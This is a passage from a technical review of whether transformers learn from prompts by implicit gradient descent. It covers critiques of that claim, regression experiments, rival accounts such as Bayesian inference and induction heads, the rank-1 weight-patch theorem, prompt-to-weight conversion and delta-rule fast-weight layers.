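Deutch and colleagues also corrected the attention score comparison, so that it compared changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves. They then added a baseline missing from the original study, a model with random weights. An untrained model can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows between "prompting" and fine-tuning must come from the architecture or the measure. Averaging their results over the five tasks in this comparison gives:

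| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and LayerNorm trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On attention outputs, the trained model was no more similar to its fine-tuned version than the untrained one was. This undermines the main internal evidence for implicit fine-tuning. The result for attention scores is less damaging than the paper's summary suggests. The trained model did better on average, although it had no advantage on two of the five tasks.

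### Why a forward pass cannot copy ordinary fine-tuning

Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the claim. Fine-tuning changes a layer's weights based on the error that the backward pass carries back through all the later layers. When a model processes a prompt in a forward pass, each layer's output depends only on the layers before it. The third layer, for example, has no access to what the twentieth will compute, so it cannot make the change that fine-tuning would make.

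They therefore tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. It treats each layer's output as the model's final output, computes a prediction and a loss from it, and updates only that layer. This variant resembled prompting more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did. The corrected averages rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. Both are still low, and the researchers could not rule out that side effects, such as the variant's larger updates, contributed to the increase. Their measures also assume that every layer performs a step, so they could miss a model in which only some layers do.

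Part of the dispute comes from using "gradient descent" to mean two different things. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the forward pass improves a small linear model whose gradient is just an error multiplied by an input. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer itself, which has a far more complicated gradient, so evidence for the first kind isn't evidence for this one. Deutch and colleagues mention a 2023 construction by Panigrahi and colleagues, in which the forward pass of one transformer carries out the backward pass of a smaller one, but know of no sign that this happens in real models.

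### From some possible weights to the weights of real models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, a critique that first circulated in 2023, make a related distinction between two hypotheses:

1. For any weights that pre-training on natural data produces, and for any well-defined task, learning from a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent on the model or some part of it.
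2. For a given task, there are some weights for which this is true.

The constructions prove the second hypothesis, but Dai and colleagues need something like the first. Shen and colleagues also count the trained regression models as evidence for the second. Those models were trained and tested on the same narrow family of tasks, always presented as pairs followed by a question, which is not how models are pre-trained on text. Shen and colleagues later concede that their first hypothesis may be too strong and that a reasonable version would limit the tasks or the number of examples, though nobody knows which limits to set.

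Shen and colleagues then looked in real models for signs of the constructed matrices, which are mostly zeros. If the input and the output each take up 4,096 numbers, the length of a token vector in LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, then the key and query matrices each have 8,192 rows and columns. Only 4,096 of the roughly 67 million entries in each are not zero, so both are more than 99.99% zeros. The value matrix is about 75% zeros. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted those below a small threshold. The share of such weights in LLaMA-7B was far lower than the construction requires, and results were similar in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

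This shows that LLaMA-7B does not contain the published matrices as written. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the same algorithm, because zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate all the token vectors and adjust the matrices to match, attention computes the same result and the zeros disappear. The construction keeps inputs and outputs in separate entries of a vector for convenience, but little in pre-training favors that separation.

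A similar answer applies to their evidence from training. They compared versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pre-training, and found that the weights kept changing while the ability to learn from prompts stayed about the same. They conclude that many settings of the weights have this ability and that a proof for one setting is not enough. That is a fair demand on the theory, but different settings can carry out the same calculation, so the weights can change while the calculation stays the same.

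Another objection is that the projection matrix contains the learning rate divided by the number of examples. Stored weights are fixed before a user supplies any examples, so they cannot depend on that number, and with no examples the formula divides by zero. This is a real defect of the linear construction, but softmax attention avoids it because its shares always sum to 1, so it averages over however many tokens there are.

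### The order of the examples

The best-known argument of Shen and colleagues concerns the order of examples. If learning from a prompt is equivalent to some training algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before it changes any weight, so order makes no difference. Language models, however, often give different answers when the same examples appear in another order. Rezaee (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Replacement* that this follows from the design of GPT-style models, which mark the position of each token and allow only earlier tokens to influence it.

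Shen and colleagues measured the difference by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification task in 10 random orders. They recorded how much the probability of each next token varied between orders and added up the variation over the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

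The argument rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent. But Dai and colleagues compared prompting with training on one example at a time, where order matters. For example, no single weight can fit both (1, 2) and (2, 2) exactly. If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, training on (1, 2) and then (2, 2) moves it to 0.2 and then 0.52, while the reverse order moves it to 0.4 and then 0.56. A full-batch step moves it to 0.3 in either case. For this reason Deutch and colleagues, who are skeptical of the strong claim, say that sequential training easily answers the objection.

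Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and also tested stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, and Adam. Prompting was still clearly more sensitive to the order of examples than either, even with batches of a single example. However, Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the examples and took readings every 20 passes, whereas Dai and colleagues made only one pass. Shen and colleagues also found that sensitivity to order declined as training went on, as one would expect once the model has fitted all eight examples. Their published schedule does not include a reading after the first pass, which would be the informative one. A defender can therefore still claim that prompting resembles one sequential pass, but would have to show that the amount of sensitivity matches too, which the similarity scores do not establish.

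### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues also directly compared the model's predictions under in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from each of four classification tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, because earlier work had suggested that an implicit model might be located there. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods had in common, and how well the probabilities of those tokens agreed.

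Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. Outputs from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were more similar to each other than either was to a fine-tuned model's outputs. The gap was about the same size in four models ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With a single example, some version of fine-tuning usually came close to prompting in accuracy, but the version depended on the task, and the probabilities still differed.

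One of Shen and colleagues' control experiments weakens this evidence. They compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and lengths of training, and most pairs also had little overlap. A low overlap score therefore cannot show that two methods work differently, because two runs of gradient descent can also score low. The tests on single layers are limited too, because no one knows which part of the model an implicit learner would occupy, and they could not search every possible part. They call the equivalence "an open hypothesis" and offer no alternative mechanism.

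All these results come from outdated models. LLaMA-7B came out in early 2023 and most of the others are older, while leading models in 2026 are far larger, accept much longer prompts and go through extensive further training after pre-training. No one appears to have published a repeat of the similarity measurements or the order test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Longer prompts would help with one gap, because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 512 examples but could not fit that many into its prompt for comparison.

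*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a more recent attempt at the reverse, training models so that a gradient update affects them the way a prompt does. This would be unnecessary if ordinary fine-tuning already had that effect.

### Regression models outside their training data

Language models are hard to study because nobody knows in advance which algorithm a prompt requires. Critics have returned to regression, which has a known correct method, and run harder tests.

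Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used almost the same set-up as Garg and colleagues, but drew every training input from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional part of the 20-dimensional space. They then tested the model on inputs from the other half and from the whole space. The transformer failed on these inputs, although least squares handles them as well as any others, given enough examples. It failed similarly when the researchers restricted the hidden weight vectors, rather than the inputs, to half the space. Even on familiar inputs, the transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

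Hill and colleagues also found that the model's activations varied mainly along the same two directions from prompt to prompt when the prompts were like those in training, but not when they were unfamiliar. The strength of this pattern in a prompt predicted the model's error well. They conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain the model's behavior.

Transformers had done better in earlier tests. Garg and colleagues changed the prompts in several ways after training and found that their model's error rose only gradually and stayed close to that of least squares. With noisy outputs, the model even reproduced the known peak in least squares error when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) likewise reports that transformers approximate least squares and ridge regression better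 than simpler networks do when the shift is mild. Hill and colleagues reply that the successful test by Garg and colleagues changed how the examples related to the test input within a prompt, but not how the prompt related to the training data. Their own shift is also more extreme, since training covered only half of the space.

Other studies support Hill and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on familiar data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a "cliff" in models trained to fit polynomials. Their predictions degrade sharply under a shift in the data that leaves classical regression exact. Liu, Grogan and colleagues report in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the squared error of transformers levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than that of simple algorithms such as gradient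 descent. The models they trained even struggled to learn to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry, and a gradient step consists of such products.

These failures rule out a general-purpose regression algorithm that works on any data, but they do not rule out gradient descent altogether. Theorists have proved that a single layer of linear attention learns to take a gradient step, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that this same layer fails when the distribution of inputs changes. It fails even if training included prompts with many different distributions, though larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in the experiments. Ahn and colleagues showed that the layer stores a separate step size for each direction and that training sets these to suit the training data. Training does not set the step sizes for directions that never occurred in that data.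 A transformer could therefore take gradient steps and still fail Hill and colleagues' test.

Training can also produce accurate regression in a forward pass by a method other than gradient descent, as a very simple case shows. Fitting a line exactly requires a division, which linear attention cannot perform but layer normalisation can approximate. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction based on this approximation. In some experiments, small transformers trained with a penalty on large weights mainly used this construction, along with some further mechanism that the paper does not identify.

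### Rival explanations

The main alternative to gradient descent is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, pre-training teaches a model many tasks, and the examples in a prompt help it work out which of them the user wants. Its answer averages over the candidate tasks:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{question})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{examples})$$

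Suppose a model assigns equal probability to translation into French and into Spanish. The pair "piano: piano" fits both, so for "house:" it would give "maison" and "casa" half the probability each. After "dog: chien", almost all the probability moves to French, though the model has not learned any French from the prompt. The Alignment Forum post makes the same point about questions on capital cities, where the model already contains the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the examples only show that the user wants a true answer.

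The results of Hill and colleagues fit this account in one respect, because a Bayesian learner would also fail on half of the space if every weight vector in training came from the other half. It would give the unseen half no probability. But the Bayesian account describes what a model computes, not how, so it and the gradient descent account can both be true. The transformers of Akyürek and colleagues matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian statistics prescribes, and gradient descent is one way to approximate that answer. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents the two as separate theoretical perspectives and does not choose between them on the evidence.

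The second alternative is the induction head, a mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. It uses two attention layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token. The second uses this information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieve the tokens that followed them. After "red, blue, red, green, red, blue, red", it finds that "red" was followed by "blue" twice and "green" once, and predicts "blue" with a probability of two thirds.

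This is closer to the gradient descent account than it looks. Represent each colour by its own entry in a vector, with a 1 for the colour present and 0 elsewhere, and treat the six neighbouring pairs as examples for a linear model with weights of zero. One gradient step with a learning rate of 2 gives the output for "red" as

$$\frac{2}{6}\,(2 \times \text{blue} + 1 \times \text{green})$$

which is again two thirds and one third. The copying in the first layer is also what von Oswald and colleagues found in transformers that received inputs and outputs as separate tokens. For this prompt, "looking up what came next" and "one step of gradient descent" describe the same arithmetic.

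A third proposal is that the model condenses the examples into a single vector, which steers its later layers towards the task. Two groups introduced this idea in 2023, one calling the vectors "task vectors" and the other "function vectors". The proposal fits well with Bayesian inference, because such a vector could encode which task the model has identified.

The most detailed recent evidence suggests that these mechanisms compete during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and the model had to predict the next state. The model could do this well by counting the transitions in the sequence, which works for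 any chain, or by identifying which training chain the sequence came from and recalling that chain's table, which needs a shorter sequence but works only for the training chains.

Models trained on few chains memorised them, while models trained on many learned to count. With an intermediate number, the models first learned to count, but with more training they switched to recall and lost the ability to handle new chains. Gibson and colleagues tracked these changes by comparing the models' predictions with those of four Bayesian predictors, which used either recall or counting, with or without information about neighbouring states.

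They also traced the circuits responsible by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Counting relied on an induction head. For recall, the first layer encoded pairs of neighbouring states, and attention in the second layer averaged these over the whole sequence to produce a task vector. The last MLP used this vector to produce the right probabilities. Which circuit appeared first depended on how quickly each formed during training. They also found evidence of a limit on how many chains the recall circuit could store. In a simplified model, however, Gibson and colleagues found that under some conditions the recall circuit could also handle new chains. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce the same optimal predictions, so testing only the outputs cannot distinguish them.

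These transformers had two layers and a vocabulary of ten symbols, so the results only suggest what might happen in language models. Still, they make it less plausible that one mechanism explains every prompt. To complete "dog:" after three English-French word pairs, a language model has to recall "chien" from its weights. Given a list of unfamiliar number pairs, it has nothing to recall and has to work out the rule from the prompt. It may well handle the two prompts in different ways, but none of these studies has traced both in the same large model.

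## Why any prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

A language model might use its prompt to recall a fact, copy an earlier pattern or fit a small model to the examples. In each case, a slightly different model could have given the same output without the prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformers and gave a formula for the small change to the MLP weights that replaces the prompt. Earlier theory mostly needed linear attention and prompts made of examples with answers. This result, which the Google Research team has since revised, covers standard attention, any prompt and any stored weights. Its proof takes only a few lines and none of them involves learning, even though the result looks like the general proof of implicit fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues lacked.

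### The formula and its proof

Take a single transformer layer, with attention followed by an MLP. Dherin and colleagues call this a block. Let $x$ be the token from which the model predicts the next one. They call it the query, though it is not the same thing as the query vectors inside attention. Let $C$ be the context, meaning the text before $x$. Attention passes the vector $A(C, x)$ to the MLP when the context is present, and $A(x)$ when the token stands alone. The difference is the context vector:

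$$\delta = A(C, x) - A(x)$$

The MLP first multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix $W$, and everything it does afterwards depends only on that product. If a different matrix turned $A(x)$ into the same product, the MLP's output would be the same too. Dherin and colleagues add this matrix to $W$:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^T}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A(x)$, which equals $A(x)^TA(x)$. To prove that the new matrix works, multiply it by $A(x)$:

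$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = WA(x) + W\delta\,\frac{A(x)^TA(x)}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2} = WA(x) + W\delta = WA(C, x)$$

The only condition is that $A(x)$ is not zero.

The change has rank 1, which means it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Its output is always a multiple of the fixed vector $W\delta$, in proportion to how far the input points along $A(x)$. Many other matrices would also give the right product, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries, and Dherin and colleagues call it the minimal token-patch. The formula can also turn just part of a context, such as a list of examples, into a weight change and leave the rest of the prompt in place.

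The proof does not depend on how attention computes $A(C, x)$. Dherin and colleagues point out that it also works for a recurrent network, or for any other layer that can take a context as an optional input.

### A patch that fits only one query

Suppose the vectors have two entries, $W$ is the identity matrix, and attention outputs (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The context vector is (0, 2). Since $A(x)$ has a squared length of 1, the patch is

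$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding it to $W$ and multiplying by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), as if the model had read the context.

For a second query, attention might output (0, 1) without the context. The patch multiplied by (0, 1) is (0, 0), so the patched matrix still returns (0, 1). But the context would have changed this output too, say, to (3, 1). The second query then needs its own patch, with a 3 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere.

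The first patch ignores the second query because Dherin and colleagues chose the smallest matrix that works. The first query determines only the left column of the patch, and any right column would do. Putting (3, 0) there gives a single matrix that serves both queries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix therefore can't be adjusted to fit a third query. If attention outputs (1, 1) for that query without the context, the matrix shifts the result by (3, 2). If the context would instead have shifted it by (1, 1), no single matrix is right for all three queries.

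Larger matrices can fit more queries exactly, but still only a limited number, unless the context acts on every query through one linear rule. There is no reason to expect that with softmax attention. Dherin and colleagues therefore say that, in general, a fixed change of a transformer's weights cannot represent a context exactly. They contrast their result with a 2024 result by Chen and colleagues, who wanted to convert prompts permanently into the weights of attention layers. Chen and colleagues proved that this is impossible in standard linear-attention models and had to add bias terms to the architecture.

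A patch therefore lasts for one token. Each new token in a reply needs another patch, which has to absorb the prompt and the reply so far. Patches also don't save any work, because the formula contains $A(C, x)$, and computing that requires first running the model on the prompt.

### From one block to a whole language model

In a real transformer, the block also adds the attention output directly to the MLP's result. This path bypasses $W$, so changing $W$ cannot reproduce the context's effect on it. Dherin and colleagues reproduce that effect by adding the context vector to the MLP's last bias, a stored vector that the MLP adds at the end. With both changes, the first block's output is exactly what it would have been with the context. The second block then receives the right input and can have its own patch, and the same applies to each later block.

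In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every position in the sequence. They also covered the arrangement of direct paths and layer normalisation that most language models use, which the original treatment did not match exactly. Let $f$ be the MLP's complete input for the query alone, and $g_i$ its complete input at position $i$ with the context. The patch is then

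$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^T}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

with another change to the last bias. They checked this on five-layer transformers trained on regression problems with two inputs, and the patched and ordinary predictions matched closely. Each position needed a different patch. The way the patches for different positions related to each other looked similar from block to block, but the last token's patches in different blocks had no consistent relationship. Their analysis covers a single step of generation, so they suggest studying answers that are several tokens long.

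Many current models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have no bias that could absorb the second change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that other parameters can absorb it instead. Llama can use the MLP's last weight matrix, and Gemma can use a stored vector that rescales the MLP's output. They also proved that an exact patch exists if some weights at the start of the MLP can compensate for any change in its input, and some weights at the end can add any desired vector to its output. This result does not apply if a block normalises the MLP's output without any trainable rescaling, because the output then has a maximum length and cannot make up for a large change in attention. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model with this design.

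Numerical tests agree with the algebra. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the patched and ordinary runs differed by about one part in a million. Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then regenerated the forecast without the prompt, computing new weights for each token. With 32-bit numbers, the two runs chose the same token every time. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the formula for Gemma divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A version of the patch that mostly avoids this division raised agreement to 100%. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in its prompt. On Falcon-7B, it matched every token even in bfloat16.

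These tests show that the derivations are correct and that rounding errors are manageable in practice. A mismatch would have meant that the algebra was wrong or precision was lost, not that the model fails to learn from its prompt.

### Replacing a prompt with one fixed patch

A single patch that worked for many queries would be more useful, because a user could then leave the prompt out. Dherin and colleagues look for the best compromise by least squares. For a set of sample queries, let $a_k$ be the attention output for query $k$ without the context and $\delta_k$ the context vector for that query. The matrix with the lowest total squared error is

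$$\Delta = \left(\sum_k W\delta_k\,a_k^T\right)\left(\sum_k a_k\,a_k^T\right)^{-1}$$

provided that the second sum has an inverse. For the three queries in the two-dimensional example, this compromise misses each of the correct outputs by about 0.75.

Dherin and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer trained on regression. They computed patches using 1 to 100 sample queries and tested each patch on 100 new queries. With few samples, the patch worked well on the sample queries but badly on new ones. The gap between the two narrowed steadily as the number of samples grew.

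Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the idea to Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model on a few sample questions with and without an instruction, and recorded the difference in the attention outputs. They then fitted a patch for the first layer, added it to the weights, and moved on to the next layer. Five or ten samples were enough for the simpler tasks.

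| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an entry in an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The two translation scores measure similarity in meaning rather than exact matches, and the arithmetic score is the patched model's best over ten rounds of updates. Mazzawi and colleagues also turned an instruction to make toxic sentences polite into a patch. The patch cut measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as the instruction itself (6.7%), but the new sentences kept less of the intended meaning.

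The dictionary result is weaker than it looks because the test questions used the same wording as the questions used to make the patch. When Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the same entries in different words, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with the 32-entry dictionary, and from 99% to 79.1% even with eight entries. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the patch had learned the wording of the questions along with the dictionary.

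Part of each patch is the average of the context vectors over the sample questions. Researchers were already averaging differences in activations to build "steering vectors", which they added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Others had inserted individual facts into models with rank-1 changes to MLP weights. Dherin and colleagues suggest that these editing methods act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its prompt. The shared form is weak evidence for that, because the smallest change that corrects a linear layer's output for one input is a rank-1 matrix, whatever happens inside the model when it reads a prompt.

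Unlike the theorem's patches, the fixed patches actually changed the model's weights, as happens when a system generates and stores an adapter. Mazzawi and colleagues computed these matrices and added them to the model, using only forward passes and a least-squares calculation, with no backward pass.

### Gradient descent on a loss made to order

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a learning process. Feed the context to the model one token at a time and compute a new patch after each token, always starting from the original weights $W_0$. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that attention outputs (1, 1.5) after the first token of context and (1, 2) after the second. The bottom left entry of the patch then goes from 0 to 1.5 to 2. In general, token $c_{i+1}$ changes the patched weights by

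$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\left[A(c_1, \ldots, c_{i+1}, x) - A(c_1, \ldots, c_i, x)\right]A(x)^T}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

Call the numerator $-\Delta_i$. The change is then a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = \text{trace}(\Delta_i^TW)$$

The trace multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, so the gradient of this loss is just $\Delta_i$.

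Any sequence of numbers can be described as gradient descent. Suppose that three rolls of a die give 1, 4 and 2, and we treat them as successive values of a weight $w$. The loss $-3w$ has a gradient of −3 everywhere, so a step with a learning rate of 1 raises $w$ from 1 to 4. A second step, on the loss $2w$, lowers it from 4 to 2. The rolls therefore match two steps of gradient descent, but only because we chose the losses after seeing the rolls. These losses also don't measure error, because they have no minimum. The first, for example, keeps falling as $w$ rises.

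Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that any additive sequence of updates is gradient descent on a suitable linear loss. They say the substance of their result is that the gradient measures how much each new token changes the output of attention. A token that changes nothing produces no update. This quantity is meaningful, but it does not show whether a token improves the answer, since a misleading example can also have a large influence.

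Dherin and colleagues give two further reasons to take the dynamics seriously. The first is a calculation for linear attention, in which the patches for a list of regression examples add up to one step of gradient descent on the squared error, given a particular choice of weights. Here the loss does measure error, and nobody has to adjust it after seeing the updates. However, the chosen weights closely follow von Oswald and colleagues' regression construction, and Dherin and colleagues present the calculation as proof that a model can do this, which doesn't show that a trained language model does.

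The other reason is an experiment with a one-layer transformer trained on regression problems with two inputs. Dherin and colleagues gave the model a growing list of examples and computed the implicit patch each time. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a learning rate tuned for the task. Both methods reduced the test loss in similar ways, and the implicit and explicit updates remained "highly aligned", meaning they pointed in similar directions.

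This is the paper's best evidence that the patches are connected to learning, because the directions could have been unrelated. But it comes from a tiny model trained on exactly this kind of problem, and the experiment lacks the control that Deutch and colleagues used, a model with random weights.

In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network of comparable size. With attention, the updates shrank towards zero as the list of examples grew, while the recurrent network's updates stayed erratic. They think this may explain why recurrent networks are worse at learning from prompts. But attention outputs an average of values, and the hundredth item usually shifts an average less than the second does, so the updates could also shrink in an untrained layer.

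Goldwaser and colleagues extend the gradient form to Llama and Gemma and argue that it makes the patches more than rearranged algebra. But the losses in their derivation contain the weight changes that the gradient steps are supposed to produce, so the objection about the die applies here too.

### Equivalent computations and executed ones

Suppose a shop's program multiplies a price of £3 by the quantity a customer enters. When the quantity rises from 2 to 4, the total rises from £6 to £12. A price of £6 with the old quantity would have given the same total. This is the theorem with one number in place of each vector, and the formula gives the same price change, £3 × 2 × 2 / 2² = £3. We could therefore describe the new input as an implicit price update, although nobody would say that the program had learned a new price.

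The theorem also holds whatever effect the context has. A patch exists even for a page of gibberish, or for examples with wrong answers that make the model worse. Like the algebra of Dai and colleagues, the theorem holds for any weights. Dherin and colleagues themselves say that their dynamics hold even for the weights a network has before training starts. The existence of a patch is therefore not evidence of learning, which would have to come from a test that a model without the ability to learn would fail.

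In Innocenti and Achour's generalised formula, $g_i$ can belong to a different token from $f$. The patch can therefore account for a change of token as well as for the context, making a block that reads only the last token give the output for an earlier one. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many changes of weights would reproduce the same output, and that in theory changing the last layer alone would be enough, although this caused numerical problems. We therefore cannot use the equivalence to determine which layers do the adapting, or how.

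Dherin and colleagues use "implicit" to mean that the weight update belongs to a computation "that is never performed on the hardware". The context vector compares a run with the context to a run without it, and an ordinary forward pass performs only one of them. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise say that their result does not imply that a transformer executes this learning algorithm. An earlier abstract, which Google Research lists under Mazzawi and Wunder (2025), suggested that the mechanism may be the reason language models can learn in context, but the revised paper suggests only that it may help explain this ability.

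The regression models of von Oswald and colleagues are stronger evidence of learning, since their attention layer carries out the arithmetic of a gradient step. Researchers have to examine a language model's activations to find out whether it does something similar, because a theorem about outputs alone cannot show this.

The difference also shows in the computer's memory. Suppose one GPU is answering two customers at the same time, who have given the model different prompts. The theorem assigns each customer a separate patched matrix, and a new one for every token of each reply, but the GPU holds only the original $W$ and uses it for both customers.

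## Systems that change their own weights while answering

In some systems, the GPU would hold different weights for the two customers. The simplest keep a small matrix for each conversation and rewrite it as they read. Some run gradient descent on part of the model, using the customer's text as training data, and others use a second network to turn a document into extra weights. These systems compute their weight changes and then use them, whereas an ordinary forward pass never computes the weight patches that Dherin and colleagues describe.

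### A matrix in place of the KV cache

Because linear attention has no softmax, we can move the brackets in its output $o_t$ for the query $q_t$:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^Tq_t) = \left(\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,k_i^T\right)q_t = S_t\,q_t$$

The model therefore doesn't have to store the earlier keys and values. It can store the matrix $S_t$, which starts at zero, and add one product to it for each new token:

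$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,k_t^T$$

Unlike a KV cache, $S$ stays the same size as the text gets longer. The layer multiplies $S$ by the query just as other layers multiply their inputs by stored weights, so researchers call the entries of $S$ fast weights. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) connects linear attention to a two-network design from 1991. In that design, as *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) describes it, a slow network generates changes to the weights of a fast network while the system runs. In linear attention, the slow network consists of the matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$, which ordinary training sets in advance, and the fast network is $S$.

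Simple addition cannot correct an earlier entry. Suppose each value is a single number and each key is a pair of numbers. A text gives a figure of 4 and later corrects it to 10, both times with the key (1, 0). The matrix goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and then to (14, 0). A query of (1, 0) now returns 14 instead of 10.

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, fixes this by treating recall as a regression problem. The key is the input, the value is the correct answer, and the loss is half the squared error:

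$$\ell_t(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Sk_t - v_t\rVert^2$$

As for any linear model, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, $(Sk_t - v_t)\,k_t^T$. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that each update is one step of gradient descent on this loss:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T$$

The stored weights compute the learning rate $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token itself.

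With a learning rate of 1, the matrix returns 0 for the first token, where the value is 4, so the error is 4 and the matrix becomes (4, 0). For the second token, the matrix returns 4 where the value is 10. The rule adds only the difference of 6, so the matrix becomes (10, 0), and a query of (1, 0) returns 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored number would go from 0 to 2 and then to 6, each time moving halfway from the old entry to the new value.

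A third token can still damage the entry. If its key is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is 1, the matrix returns 6, which is too high by 5. The rule adds −5 × (0.6, 0.8), and the matrix becomes (7, −4). The new key now correctly returns 1, but the old key returns 7 instead of 10. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere this way, but if each key has only two numbers, there can be only two such keys. Real layers have longer keys, so the limit is higher but still fixed.

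All the keys in the example have length 1. Each update multiplies the error for its key by $1 - \beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$. With a key of length 2 and a learning rate of 1, that factor is −3, so an error of 6 becomes −18 and keeps growing in size with every repetition. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore requires keys to be scaled to length 1, and gives the whole update in a few lines of matrix arithmetic. The code has no backward pass through the network because the gradient depends only on the error and the key.

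Von Oswald and colleagues had to choose their layer's stored weights so that its values would be errors. A delta-rule layer computes the error explicitly, so it takes a gradient step with any stored weights, even random ones, and we can tell that gradient descent takes place without examining the layer's activations. But the loss measures how well the layer recalls its own values from its own keys, so the step helps with a user's task only if earlier training has made those keys and values useful.

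Newer versions also make old entries in the matrix fade. Gated DeltaNet does this by multiplying the whole matrix by a factor of at most 1 before each write. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each entry of the key, according to *KDA+* (2026). *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) reports that the delta rule has a better memory capacity than plain addition and has outperformed it in several domains.

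### Gradient descent on the customer's text

If a small MLP replaces the matrix $S$, the gradient is no longer just the error times the key, and the layer needs its own small backward pass. This is one form of test-time training, which updates some of a model's weights on the input it is processing. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes TTT-E2E, a method that starts from layers of this type and replaces each layer's separate recall loss with the whole model's next-token loss from pre-training.

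The model is a transformer whose attention layers look back over only about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it takes a gradient step on them:

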